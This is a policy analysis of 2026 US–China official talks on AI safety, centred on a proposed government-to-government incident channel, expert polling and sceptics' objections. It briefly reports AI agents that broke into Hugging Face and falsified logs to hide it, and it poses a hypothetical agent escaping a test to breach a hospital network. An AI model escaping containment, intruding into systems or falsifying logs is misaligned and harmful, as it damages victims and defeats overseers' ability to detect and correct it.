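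It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place as a separate meeting. Experts had expected a round of talks around the Shenzhen summit, but Xinhua describes only the leaders' conversation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Most of the unresolved issues there concern trade, including tariff cuts and a truce that expires on January 10, 2027.

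### What brought the governments back

The new hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model are the best-documented cause of the May agreement. American officials named the model as the reason while the talks were being prepared, and Bessent mentioned it in an interview during the visit. Chinese analysts were also writing about it. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a prominent foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos in an essay on the day Trump arrived. Remler told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed by the model "to the point of despair".

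The July break-in at Hugging Face may have influenced what the governments agreed in September, though it came too late to explain what happened in May. Bessent talked in May about keeping models away from non-state actors, and by September he was proposing that governments warn each other about incidents. Officials had been exploring an emergency line before July, so the break-in probably gave them a reason to hurry and a clearer idea of what the line was for.

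At a summit in South Korea in October 2025, Trump and Xi set up an economic track under Bessent and He and a political one under their top diplomats, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The two sides negotiated over AI on the economic track, alongside tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. An agreement to talk about AI requires little of either side and gives leaders something to announce at a summit. Using the economic track also ties the AI talks to the trade relationship, so they could suffer if the trade truce breaks down.

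American leverage may also have helped. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in an AFP report published by The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve the discussions. If Chan is right, an official channel is easier to open while the stronger side is still confident of its lead, which supports starting early.

The incident channel resembles what participants in the unofficial dialogues had proposed. Xiao Qian, a member of the Brookings–Tsinghua group, called in May for communication mechanisms for AI incidents, and on September 3 she suggested that agencies name emergency contact points. Bessent announced the American proposal 17 days later. The timing suggests that the idea came from the dialogues, but doesn't prove it. Both governments had considered an emergency line since 2023, and Bessent presented the September version as an American idea.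 Nobody has publicly identified a memo or briefing that brought the idea from a dialogue into the negotiations.

The understanding on military decisions doesn't closely follow the experts' advice either. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua proposed building on the 2024 nuclear statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and working out detailed controls for nuclear systems. The understanding Bessent described applies the statement's principle to more kinds of military action, but it brings in no other country and contains no details.

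The influence of the International AI Safety Report is easier to see. Xiao organises her proposed agenda for the official dialogue around the report's three categories of risk, and the CICIR essay cites it as evidence that AI capabilities are advancing quickly. Chinese experts are using an assessment with a British secretariat to argue for talks with Washington. Neither text is an official decision, however, and the agreement itself refers only to "risks and benefits".

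Xiao also says that unofficial groups are already discussing many of the technical issues, and that the main obstacles are political. This seems the fairest reading of the unofficial work. The experts had material ready, including definitions and lists of topics, but there is little sign that the officials who negotiated in 2026 used it.

### Thirteen people's expectations

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, asked 13 people what an official dialogue could achieve. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and six were involved in unofficial AI talks or AI safety work. Kimmel published the results shortly before the September summit.

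Each person rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for both feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, and value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Both groups thought cooperation on the topics would be valuable but disagreed about whether it would happen. The former officials put only two topics above 50% for feasibility, which presumably means above the middle of the scale: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

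When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

- the risk that current or near-future models could help someone build chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

He thinks the first three did well because experts can discuss them technically and neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons.

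The poll is far too small to show what either profession believes. If one of the seven former officials had rated a topic 5 instead of 1, the group's average would have risen by more than half a point on a five-point scale. Kimmel also recruited people from his own contacts, with some referrals for the second group, so people who share his views may have been more likely to take part. He polled no serving officials, and the former officials were all American. People who give time to unofficial talks are also likely to be hopeful about dialogue.

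Still, the gap between the groups is plausible and worth a larger study. The former officials had watched agreements with China fail for reasons unrelated to the subject under discussion, and people in private meetings can more easily set those reasons aside. If the gap is real, officials will tend to find recommendations from unofficial dialogues naive. Kimmel concludes that AI safety experts need to present their ideas differently to policymakers who have been through years of difficult talks with China.

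Events since then are a weak test of the ratings. The governments agreed the same month to set up an incident channel, which was not among the four leading topics. But Kimmel had asked about meaningful progress, and a promise to set up a channel may not count as that.

### Why sceptics expect little

Some critics think China benefits from talks that produce no agreement, because the rules stay the same while negotiations continue, and a government that is catching up may welcome the time. The Los Angeles Times describes a related worry, that Beijing will claim to be behind and ask for concessions, as American officials now think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Kimmel notes that either government might want talks to look responsible or to delay binding rules.

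Both governments can also sign the same words and mean different things by them. In July, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American might take that as a promise to protect users, while a Chinese official might mean protecting China's technology from foreigners. In a 2015 cyber agreement, for example, both governments promised not to support the theft of trade secrets "with the intent" of helping their own companies, but neither trusted the other to judge intent. The same difficulty applies to the AI incident channel, because the most important fact about a break-in would often be whether it was deliberate.

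Political crises are another danger. China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change in 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and it did not answer the call over the balloon in 2023. A government could easily suspend an AI channel in a similar crisis.

Sceptics gained a new example in the week of the Shenzhen summit. On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through foreign data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In September, Xiao had asked both governments not to impose new restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Frudd reports that Bessent, in the interview where he announced the military understanding,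 also blamed Chinese models for "any SI-based attack that you see". An American official who believes that will find it hard to accept a Chinese assurance that an attack was an accident.

But the meeting went ahead, and the leaders discussed AI safety days after a new restriction. In Geneva in 2024, by contrast, export controls had dominated the discussion. This is modest evidence that the two countries can keep discussing AI safety during a dispute over chips. However, the leaders also had a great deal of trade at stake, and might have met whatever was on the agenda for AI.

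Kimmel accepts many of the sceptics' points. He says that export controls should stay in the economic talks and that the two countries will never agree about censorship, but that this still leaves risks that threaten them both. This division is reasonable, although it is hard to keep the subjects apart when Bessent is responsible for both. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. But he told a panel that dialogue could help each government understand the risks, VOA reports.

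Several Chinese analysts respond by proposing more limited cooperation, which would be less exposed to rivalry. Xiao called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and wants to start with narrow problems where both sides plainly share a risk. In an essay summarised by AI Safety China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says cooperation should be reciprocal, open to developing countries, and limited to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control and crisis communication. She adds that China would not accept risk assessments designed by the United States alone.

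A minimal arrangement of this kind is probably more likely to last than a treaty, because a government can keep it going without trusting the other side or giving up a capability. It would also achieve less, because two governments could exchange incident reports for years, as agreed, while both raced to build more dangerous models.

### What the incident channel still needs

Even the channel's basic terms are unsettled. The September announcements did not specify a starting date, which incidents would count, or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

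Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. For a warning to do any good, five things have to happen:

1. The company notices what its agent has done.
2. It tells the US government.
3. Officials decide that the incident is serious enough to report.
4. Someone in Washington contacts the right person in Beijing.
5. That person believes the message and can act on it.

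The first step is hard because the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, and a legal duty to report covers only the incidents a company knows about. The second step depends on the domestic reporting rules that Paul Triolo, the technology policy specialist, considers the first requirement. California's frontier AI law contains some, but a channel between national governments needs nationwide rules in both countries.

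For the third step, the governments need a threshold. Triolo thinks a likely one is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutting down. Triolo's threshold would lead to more messages, which would keep the line in use and let the people at each end get to know one another, but each message might reveal a weakness. Under Chan's, the line could go unused for years and then have to work in an emergency.

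Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks the two leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or something equally critical. That requires a procedure for deciding which messages go to them.

Staffing is just as unsettled. Triolo says the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The people who negotiated the channel came from trade and finance, but its operators will have to tell a malfunctioning AI agent from an attack. CAISI seems a natural home for these staff in the United States, but China's AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of research organisations, may not have the authority to speak for Beijing. Triolo adds that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides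 protect sensitive information. If that information isn't protected, companies would have good reason to tell their governments as little as possible.

The last step is the hardest, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. Timing could help, because a warning that arrives before the victim notices anything is more believable, since a real attacker would lose the advantage of surprise by sending it. Speed may therefore matter more than detail in the first message, which favours Xiao's suggestion of starting with named contact points. She has also proposed joint or parallel exercises, which the two governments could use to measure how long a practice warning takes to get from a company in one country to an official in the other.
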